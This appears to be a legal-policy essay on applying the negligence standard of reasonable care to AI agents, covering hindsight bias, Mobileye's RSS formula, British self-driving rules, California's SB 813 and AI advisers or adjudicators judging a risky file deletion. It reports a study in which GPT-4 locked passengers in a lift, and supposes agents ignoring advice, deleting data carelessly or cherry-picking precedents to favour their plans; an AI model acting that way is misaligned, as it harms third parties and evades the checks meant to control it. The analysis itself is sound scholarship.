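Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments of care. Participants considered whether a city should keep an operator on a drawbridge over the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group took part in an imaginary hearing before anything had happened, and 24% of them thought the city should pay for the operator. The other group got matching evidence as jurors in a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not having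 paid. Some jurors also heard an instruction meant to counter hindsight, but it made no significant difference.

Part of the gap may come from the setting, since a hearing about public spending may put people in a different mood from a trial with a flooded plaintiff. But both groups had the same evidence about the danger, and the jurors rated the flood as more likely.

A flood does tell people something about the risk of floods. Suppose that beforehand the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which averages 5.5%. A flood is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after one flood the odds are ten to one in its favour, and the average rises:

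$$\tfrac{10}{11} \times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 1\% \approx 9.2\%$$

The city should use the 9.2% figure when it plans for next winter, but a juror who uses it to judge last winter's decision blames the city for not knowing something that only the flood revealed.

The Stanford results weakly suggest the same habit. Wu and colleagues asked another group which facts they would change to undo the harm. The group's choices correlated strongly (0.84) with the facts that others had said would be different for a reasonable person. People may be calling an act unreasonable because changing it would have prevented the harm. The correlation doesn't prove this, since careless acts do tend to be the ones that cause harm.

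The best candidate for the human judgment a developer should try to match is that of people who know what the agent could have known, including the costs, and who decide before anyone knows the outcome. No experiment on models described here used that baseline. Actual verdicts are still worth predicting, for the reasons in the previous section, but a city that copied the jurors would staff its bridge every winter against a flood that three-quarters of the people at the hearing thought too unlikely to justify the staffing.

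### Do models have hindsight bias?

This would be easy to test by giving a model the evidence about the bridge in one session, giving it the same evidence plus news of the flood in another, and comparing the answers. Models are better subjects for this than people, because a person who has learned of the flood can't forget it and start again. Yet no one seems to have published a version of Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment with current models.

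Language models may show some hindsight bias, because much of their training text about accidents was written by people who already knew how they ended. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting biased writing in news, lists "they should have known" among the phrases that signal this bias. Injured people say roughly the same thing in most negligence claims. News reports and judgments used as training text will contain many such statements, but much less about precautions that people sensibly left out, because no accident followed to write about.

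*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a related problem in finance. A model asked to "forecast" a past share price may reproduce information from articles published afterwards. One check is to give the model only the company's name and the date, with no news, and see whether it still gets the direction of the price right. Tests of a model's foresight on real accidents should include a similar check. If the model can say how an accident ended from the place and date alone, its judgment of what was foreseeable deserves very little weight.

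Agents that learn from experience could err in the opposite direction. Some write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether such lessons let luck in one decision influence the next. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people do something similar when they rate the same decision more highly because it turned out well. If deleting files without a backup carries a 1% risk of harm, nothing goes wrong 99 times in 100, and the obvious lesson is that backups are unnecessary. Checking the agent's estimates against results, as the previous section suggested, would guard against this too, provided that the lessons are drawn from thousands of deletions at once.

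### Would the agent notice the danger?

A model could pass every one of these tests and still be a careless agent. In the truck case, the model is given the precaution, its price, the expected loss, and how many others would have taken it, so it only has to judge what is reasonable. Nobody has told the agent with the old files that another business's data might be inside, so it has to think of that possibility, decide whether it is worth checking, and estimate the odds. If the possibility never occurs to the agent, it won't apply its judgment of what is reasonable, however good that judgment is.

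Many human accidents happen this way too. In Jaeger's fourth experiment, 53 people judged individuals, most of whom had failed to see or hear something, forgotten something or reacted too slowly. Custom mattered here as well, with an average score of 6.6 when nobody else would have avoided the accident and 13.7 when 90% would have. But the participants read about the danger in the story, so they were judging somebody else's failure to notice it and didn't have to notice it themselves.

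A better test would compare a model's judgments with its actions. An experimenter could hide a client's only copy of some records among old folders in a simulated office, then ask the model, acting as an agent, to free up space. In a separate session, the same model would read about an agent that deleted those folders without looking inside and say whether that was careless. Suppose the model calls the deletion careless in 95 of 100 trials, but looks inside the folders in only 40 of 100 trials when it is the agent. It would know what care requires but often fail to take it, and a written test alone would miss that failure.

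Checking also takes time, and an agent that opened every folder and wrote to every possible owner would never finish. How much to check is also a question of reasonable care, but the written cases leave it out because they already supply the relevant facts.

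## Can a public authority fix the standard before machines act?

If a legislature or regulator had already decided how much checking reasonable care requires, an agent clearing out old folders could look up the answer. Unlike a developer, a public authority also has the standing to settle the question, so its answer would partly meet the sceptic's authority claim as well as the knowledge claim. But lawmakers cannot list all the situations in advance, an obstacle Hart described.

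### A command for every situation

Software might be able to list in advance what a standard requires in each situation. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes a new form of law called the micro-directive. Lawmakers state a goal, such as safer roads without much slower travel. Software predicts which actions would serve that goal in each situation and turns the predictions into a vast catalogue of simple commands. When somebody faces a choice, the system sends them the command that fits. A driver in thick fog might see a limit of 28 mph on the dashboard, and 60 mph on the same road an hour later.

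Each command is as definite as a speed limit, and the driver knows it before acting. It also takes account of the fog and the traffic, as a standard would. Kaplow left rare situations to a standard because somebody has to pay to study each one beforehand. Casey and Niblett argue that if software makes that study cheap, lawmakers no longer have to choose between rules and standards.

The main objection is that the software can't choose the goal. If lawmakers told it only to minimise road deaths, it would order people to stay at home on most days. Suppose that slowing traffic from 40 to 30 mph in fog would save one life a year and add a total of 500,000 hours to drivers' journeys. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $10, the slower speed costs $5 million for each life saved, and if an hour is worth $30, it costs $15 million. An authority that would spend $10 million to save a life should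 order the slower speed if an hour is worth $10, but not if it is worth $30. Lawmakers who write "reasonable speed" never have to say what they think an hour or a life is worth, but under micro-directives they would have to set those values or leave a programmer to do it.

Predictions also depend on past records, so the catalogue could miss an unusual danger such as Menlove's haystack, just as a written list of rules could.

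Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* takes nearly the opposite view of how computers will change law. It argues that better legal search and prediction will make it easier to foresee how courts will apply a standard. Standards and judge-made law would then become somewhat less uncertain while still adapting to new facts, so it concludes that lawmakers should use them more. The two views could both be right, because a catalogue makes sense for choices that millions of drivers make every day, while prediction from decided cases makes more sense for unusual ones.

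### A formula for careful driving

Engineers have already tried to write an exact standard of care for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a standard that engineers could check without waiting for accidents. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A self-driving system with exactly that rate would have about a 37% chance of completing a million hours of testing without a fatal accident. The researchers think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people. Showing that by driving would take something like 30 billion miles,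 and testers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

A public authority couldn't require a car never to be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. The only way to avoid that position is to stay parked. So the duty of care has to rest on reasonable assumptions about what other drivers will do.

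RSS starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly or seize the right of way. A driver should also take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another. Words like "recklessly" and "care" are as open-ended as the standard they are meant to explain. RSS replaces them with quantities, the simplest being the distance between two cars in the same lane.

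Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it is still speeding up at a rate *a* during that time. If it started at speed *v<sub>r</sub>*, it covers *v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ²* before its brakes come on, and by then it is travelling at *v<sub>r</sub> + aρ*. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *v* travels *v²/2b* before it stops. The rear car, braking at *b<sub>r</sub>*, therefore needs a gap at least as long as its whole stopping distance minus that of the front car, which brakes at *b<sub>f</sub>* from speed *v<sub>f</sub>*:

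$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The front car brakes harder than the rear one in this model, so if there is a gap both at the start and when both cars have stopped, they have not touched in between.

Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in half a second and may accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is

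$$10.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it needs only 38.5 metres after the response time, and the minimum gap falls to about 24 metres. The other assumptions matter too:

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 |
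| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 29 m | 1.4 |
| 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 2.9 |

### Who chooses the numbers?

The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, advises drivers on fast roads to leave a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. A car that assumes it will brake at 4 m/s² follows that advice, and one that assumes 6 m/s² does not, although both comply with the formula.

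The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². If the road is greasy and it manages only 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 28 mph. But the longer gap would cut the number of cars a lane can carry from about 2,500 an hour to 1,500, if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance. Somebody choosing between 4 and 6 m/s² is setting the standard of care, because they are weighing slower traffic against the chance and severity of a crash, much as Hand weighed the burden of keeping a bargee aboard.

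Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. At one extreme, a driver who assumed that the car in front might stop instantly would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were parked, and traffic could not flow normally.

Once somebody has chosen the numbers, RSS specifies how a car must respond when the gap becomes too short. The car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than the model assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction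 of travel, and a way to carry the proof over to working code. RSS has an advantage over a jury's standard because an inspector can check the car's planning software against it before the car is driven. But the proofs take the model's assumptions as given, so they can't show that those assumptions are reasonable.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Some of these judgments are easy to miss in the equations. Under RSS, when two cars meet head-on in a lane, the car going the wrong way is expected to brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this made sense, and most people would probably agree, but physics doesn't require it. It is a judgment about who ought to bear the burden of avoiding a crash.

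The formula is a better kind of rule than the one in *Goodman*, which required drivers to get out and look whatever the crossing was like. The formula changes with speed, and a regulator could require different values for rain or ice. But driving is unusually well suited to a formula, because a few measurable quantities determine whether two cars will collide. No similar equation determines whether an old folder contains another business's only records. A regulator could still fix part of the answer for an agent deleting files, for example by requiring it to hold them for sixty days first, but the regulator would have to choose the number of days, just as it would have to choose the 4 or the 6.

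### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has set a safety standard for self-driving vehicles in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. In deciding what is safe enough, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

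The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the phrase as the existing legal benchmark for human driving, and a driver who falls below it commits the offence of careless driving. The benchmark is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Choosing the standard took years of consultation. The Law Commissions, the public bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered requiring a self-driving vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how high to set the standard, and the Commissions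 recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The sceptic thinks only an accountable body may settle this kind of question about how much safety to demand.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation published on 17 June, sets out the ten draft principles. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, detecting hazards, driving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable people. A vehicle should adjust to the road and the weather to "maintain safe margins", but the draft doesn't specify a margin in metres or whether a car should assume braking of 4 or 6 m/s².

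The draft divides one general standard into ten narrower ones, which somebody still has to apply. For this, the department borrows from the driving test. The agency that tests learner drivers has worked with Britain's vehicle-approval agency to adapt its driving examiners' framework to self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane-keeping, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

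People already accept this kind of advance judgment in driving tests. Before a learner has hurt anyone, an examiner decides, mostly by watching, whether they drive carefully enough. But the examiner judges how someone drives in general from one short trip, so passing the test doesn't settle whether they were careful at a particular junction three years later.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to provide reliable figures, a point close to Mobileye's argument about test miles. Collision rates also vary between kinds of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions accurately. Crash figures would arrive after the decision to authorise the vehicle. These are good reasons not to fix a crash rate in advance, but much weaker reasons not to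 fix a following distance, which an examiner could measure on a test track.

Manufacturers seem to want both certainty and room for judgment. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the technology trade association techUK, supports the benchmark and the absence of numerical targets. It also calls further guidance vital to make the principles clear, and asks officials to apply them flexibly and in context. More specific guidance on what a car must do will leave officials less room to be flexible.

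The principles were not yet in force by late 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In October the department still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version. techUK expected the consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the industry expects broader deployment from 2027.

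### When a safe fleet makes a careless mistake

The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo to support its view that these vehicles can be safer than average drivers. Waymo's cars drove 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025, and had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The department points out that this is one company's record in another country.

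In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. Waymo cars had done this before, and in June the company had recalled 3,900 of them because a software problem could lead them into closed construction zones.

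A company's cars may cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers and still do something at a row of traffic cones that a careful driver would not. An injury rate averaged over millions of miles can help an authority decide whether to allow the cars on the road, but it is poor evidence of whether one of them took reasonable care at a particular construction site.

The episode also suggests that regulators, as well as courts, can improve a standard by learning from mistakes. California's regulator acted without waiting for an injured person to sue and win. Britain's Act provides for similar powers, including continuing monitoring, independent investigations and penalties, and the department says the safety principles could help officials judge a collision afterwards. An authority that sets a standard in advance needs powers like these because it will sometimes approve a car before anyone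 knows what the car will do wrong.

### Does meeting the standard protect a defendant?

Besides permission to operate, companies would like a safe harbour, a guarantee that courts won't hold them liable if they met the standard. This would deal with the overcaution that Calfee and Craswell identified. If spending $200 on care were enough to qualify, the company in the earlier example would have no reason to spend $300.

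A safe harbour would also remove the reason to fix anything the authority had missed. Suppose the company gets its certificate and then discovers that a $10 change would prevent another $100 of expected harm. With a safe harbour, it owes the victims nothing either way, so it saves $10 by leaving the danger in place. If the certificate were only evidence of care, a jury could still find the company negligent for not spending the $10.

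American courts generally take the second approach. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported cases about technical standards in fields from railways to digital platforms. It finds that complying with a standard almost never decides a case, and that violating one is rarely enough by itself to lose. Courts ask what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it covers the defendant and the danger in question, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The parties often argue over whether jurors should hear about the standard at all. The sample is small and excludes unreported decisions, and Hurwitz and Lu say they used ChatGPT in researching and drafting the article. But the main finding fits how courts have long treated custom.

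Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards because these are arriving unusually early, before engineers have much experience of what goes wrong. Railway associations developed standards for couplers and brakes over decades of accidents, and Congress later put some of that experience into law. Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will use AI standards mainly to support expert testimony and to show that a precaution was feasible, and probably won't accept them as safe harbours.

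In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a crash case, Tesla wanted to cite an industry document that sorts driving automation into levels, to show that its system needed a driver's full-time supervision. The judge allowed the document over the plaintiffs' objection, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The document helped Tesla argue about what the driver should have been doing, but jurors could accept that argument and still blame the company for how it had designed and promoted the system.

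A legislature can make a regulator's approval block negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked the patient's negligence claim under state law, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. The federal agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of that kind. Twelve years earlier, the Court had refused the same protection to a device that the agency had cleared mainly because it resembled older ones, after a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. If lawmakers give AI systems a safe harbour, the depth of the review should matter at least as much.

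In Britain, a person injured by a self-driving car may not have to prove that the company was careless. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay for damage that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The Act applies to vehicles that the government has listed, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that none were listed. The safety principles would still matter to regulators, and perhaps to an insurer seeking to recover its money from a manufacturer.

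### How California gave up on a safe harbour

A California bill, SB 813, began in 2025 with a plan for private organisations, chosen by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the AI company could have used the certificate as a defence to liability for anything except intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

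The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)*, prepared for an April 2025 hearing, objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also criticised the safeguards, because an organisation applying to certify AI systems would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed the organisation's plan for doing the work.

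The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later draft replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The change might have been smaller than it looks, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness. Legislators then dropped the presumption too. In August 2026 they also removed a proposed state commission and the plan for the state to write its own safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August changes.

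After more than a year of amendments, California's governor approved what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent auditors of AI systems, but nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself create liability. This is roughly the position that Hurwitz and Lu found in the case law.

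Another reason to make the law's audit no more than evidence is that it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires a company to have. An auditor might correctly report that a company trained its agent to check who owns a file, logged the agent's actions and reviewed complaints every month. If the agent then deleted another business's only records, a jury would still need to know whether the agent had checked who owned them.

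## Could an AI legal adviser or internal adjudicator stand in for a judge?

An auditor can check a company's procedures once a year, but each risky deletion has to be judged before it happens, and no judge will be available at two in the morning. The substitute that takes the fewest resources is the agent itself, working from a written standard. The agent could also consult an AI legal adviser, a second model whose advice it can ignore, or submit its plan to an internal adjudicator, a model inside the same system whose ruling it must follow.

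The adjudicator's job here is to interpret the standard for an agent that is willing to comply. Security monitoring, which needs different tools, should handle catching an agent that intends to break the law and hide it.

### One deletion under each design

Suppose the agent plans to delete 6,000 old folders tonight without a backup. Most have names like "Invoices 2021", but one has the name of another business.

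A written standard might require an agent to take the same care with other people's data as a conscientious records manager would. The agent asks what that person would do, notices that one folder has an odd name, and leaves it alone until somebody can say whose it is. This takes almost no effort. But if the agent decides that no records manager would fuss over one folder in 6,000, nothing else stops it from deleting the folder.

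With an adviser, the agent describes its plan to another model and asks whether reasonable care requires a backup. The adviser replies that it does for the odd folder, because nobody could replace the contents. The agent may still decide the adviser is too cautious and go ahead without a backup, as a client may ignore a private lawyer's advice.

With an adjudicator, the deletion tool won't run without its approval. The adjudicator rules that the agent may delete the invoices but must hold the other folder for sixty days and write to the business named on it. The agent can comply, drop the plan or ask a person to review the ruling, but it can't overrule the adjudicator. Government agencies are in roughly this position when the Office of Legal Counsel gives them an opinion.

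O'Keefe and colleagues expect that by the time highly capable agents are in wide use, the agents or specialist "AI lawyers" will give good legal advice at machine speed, so that agents need human lawyers only in hard cases. Part of their evidence is LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal tests. GPT-4 applied a given rule to the facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. Although those models are now old, the gap is still a good reason to give an AI adviser the text of the statute or case instead of relying on its memory.

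### An adjudicator for military robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a binding adjudicator for armed robots in a 2007 report for the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a safe speed. The robot's ordinary software could propose an attack, but the weapon could not fire without the governor's permission. The governor gave permission only if the robot's orders required the attack and nothing in the laws of war or the rules of engagement prohibited it. It also looked for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocked the attack if the expected harm was still too great relative to the target's importance.

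In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because the cemetery was a protected site. A map can show that a place is a cemetery, but not how much civilian harm a target justifies. People had to make that judgment in advance, and the governor only enforced it.

Arkin's design also had a "responsibility advisor", which advised the human operators and commanders rather than the robot. Before a mission, it showed them what they would be responsible for if the robot used force, and they had to accept that responsibility before the robot could go. It also handled their requests to override the governor. Named people would therefore answer for the machine's rulings, and a company could easily copy this arrangement for its file deletions.

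### What would a conscientious professional do?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, gives them a written standard to apply in their own reasoning. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the ways it differs from a human. This test covers much more than negligence, but Anthropic's examples of professional conduct include working carefully when nobody will check and not harming third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. The constitution also describes the moment before a destructive action as a particularly good time to pause and ask a human.

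This is more specific than telling a model to be reasonable, because a model can learn about a profession's habits. The adjustment is difficult, much as it was for jurors trying to imagine a reasonable agent. The agent could check a sample of the 6,000 folders, as a careful human would, or all of them, since it has the time. Both are sensible readings of the test, but only checking every folder is sure to find the other business's records.

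When an agent applies the test to its own plan, it also decides what a professional would do, and nobody is there to correct it. Menlove could have told himself that a prudent farmer would take the risk, but a jury made the final decision.

### Do models read the same words the same way?

A model can follow a written standard in good faith and still do something alarming. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift and was told to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 learned from a passenger that a deadly virus was spreading and that the government had ordered everyone to stay put. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, it locked them in the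 lift to keep them safe. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it released them because holding them longer might do more harm than good. Locking people in a lift is normally a tort, false imprisonment.

The researchers then measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution as rules for a chatbot's answers. Five open models judged whether the answers in a thousand real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, about recognising universal equality and wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

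Those percentages treat a single dissenter like an even split, so He and colleagues also used entropy, a measure of how divided a panel is:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here *P(y)* is the share of the panel that gave verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. If one of five judges dissents, *D* is 0.72.

The researchers tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. The simpler one was to tell every model how to read the rule. They wrote twelve instructions modelled on the canons that judges use to interpret statutes. One, for instance, called for a narrow reading based on the rule's words, and another for a broad reading based on its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement on some rules,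 but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without an instruction, the models usually read rules broadly.

An adjudicator needs to be told whether to read rules narrowly or broadly. A rule against destroying other people's property plainly covers data on a broad reading, but may not on a narrow one. Specifying which reading to use would at least keep the adjudicator's decisions consistent.

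The other method was to reword the rule. One model judged each rule under all twelve instructions, and a smaller model revised the wording until the twelve judgments agreed more closely. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" began with an average entropy of 0.413, about the value when one judgment in twelve differs from the rest. After the rule became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033.

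Most of the seven people who compared the chosen versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which is a bit surprising because reducing a risk is less demanding than minimising it. Another rule originally required the model to "respect" everyone's property rights, but the new version requires it not to "infringe" them. Someone could avoid infringing your rights without warning you that your records are about to disappear, as a person who respects your property might.

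If developers reworded "take reasonable care with other people's files" until every model agreed on its meaning, they might well end up with "back up every file before deleting it". The models would agree because the standard had become a rule, as it did when Holmes told drivers to get out of their vehicles. He et al. acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee the meaning the rulemaker intended. Their models graded chatbot answers and were given no negligence cases.

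Advisers can differ even more. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment he ran with Matthew Krzus, covering 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. Each system advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and compensating the other side in full. On identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All of them correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001.

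The systems presumably differed over whether profit is a good enough reason to break a promise. Telling them to act as the client's attorney didn't make them agree either. It raised Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's unchanged. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, and paying to leave a contract is different from carelessly destroying a stranger's records, so there is little reason to expect a 96-point gap over backups. But a company that wants a permissive adviser may be able to get one just through its choice of model.

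### Example cases as precedent

Judges make "reasonable" more definite by comparing new facts with decided cases, and some researchers want to give models a similar stock of examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes one such project. The researchers began with real questions, including a Reddit legal-advice post about a mobile game company. They proposed several responses an AI could give, and experts identified the features of the situation that mattered. A language model then altered those features to turn each question into a family of related cases. The next step would be to have models consult these cases when they face a new situation. The cases would give models context that the word "fairness" alone does not provide.

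*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a process in which the decision-maker finds past cases that may be relevant, selects the actual precedents and bases a judgment on them. In one version, people sort the retrieved cases with an interactive tool. In another, a language model sorts them and makes the judgment, with prompts that make it reason step by step.

For the old folders, the collection might include a case in which a firm wiped a former client's drive without warning. In one variant the firm gives thirty days' notice, and in another it keeps a copy. An agent that read all three could see that notice and copies matter, and might work out how far one makes up for the lack of the other.

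Someone still has to decide each variant, though. If one model both invents and decides the cases, the collection will mostly contain what that model already thought. Courts get their cases from real accidents, which are more varied than the cases lawyers invent. A developer should therefore add its agents' real mistakes and near misses to the collection, have people make the rulings, and be able to withdraw a bad ruling quickly. The adjudicator should also search the collection itself, because an agent with thousands of cases to choose from can probably find one that favours its plan.

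### Machine judges under test

Experiments that put models in the role of judge have mostly found that they apply the law more strictly than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

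An adjudicator that ignores sympathy would have some advantages, such as not approving a deletion because the employee who asked for it sounded desperate. But an adjudicator ruling on the folders may have no precedent to follow, whereas GPT-4o had one in that appeal.

A later experiment comes closer to that situation because it compared a rule with a standard. It concerned choice of law, which determines which state's law governs a dispute involving more than one state. The human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors of fact and law. They followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the AI models applied the law with complete consistency and made no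 mistakes.

The experiment is decent evidence that models can apply a loosely worded test when the facts point in one direction. It doesn't measure their judgment when reasonable people would disagree, because the experimenters needed a right answer to count mistakes. Even their standard must have favoured one state clearly enough for them to mark the other answer wrong. Pokora's crossing had no such answer, and cases like that are the ones in which an agent most needs a ruling from an internal adjudicator.

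Posner suspects that the models' strictness is a weakness. He observed that law students apply the law in a similarly rigid way, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

### How the designs compare with a court

| | Court | AI legal adviser | Internal adjudicator | Written standard in the agent's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The judge has no stake in the case and the parties can't dismiss her | The company chooses and instructs it | The company chooses and instructs it | None, because the agent judges its own plan |
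| Both sides heard | Yes | Only the agent | Only the agent, unless the developer adds an opponent | No |
| Reasons | Judges usually give them and juries usually don't | Yes, but they may not explain the answer | Yes, but they may not explain the ruling | In the agent's log, if it keeps one |
| Precedent | Higher courts' rulings bind lower courts | It can cite cases, but its answers bind nobody | It can follow its past rulings if the developer stores them | Only the examples in the text |
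| Appeal | Yes | The agent can ignore the advice | Only if the developer provides one | No |
| Binding force | Binds both parties | None | Binds the agent, but not the people it may harm | Depends on how reliably the agent follows the text |

The adjudicator is the closest to a court, but its ruling doesn't bind the other business. If the adjudicator wrongly approves the deletion, the other business can still sue, and the company can't defend itself by saying that its own software judged the plan reasonable. The ruling is at best evidence that the company tried to be careful.

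The entry on reasons is less reassuring than it looks, because it is unclear whether the reasons a model writes down are what led it to its decision. Posner lists this among the main obstacles to replacing judges. People have the same problem to some extent, but the losing side can attack a judge's reasons on appeal whether or not they were her real motive. It can attack a model's reasons in the same way, provided that somebody reads them.

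AI is already doing some of this work in disputes between people. One federal appeals judge used a model as an adviser, asking it whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this and described the answer as helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform on which AI decides disputes, which is closer to an adjudicator's role. But arbitration normally depends on both sides agreeing to it, and the business whose records are in the folder has made no such agreement.

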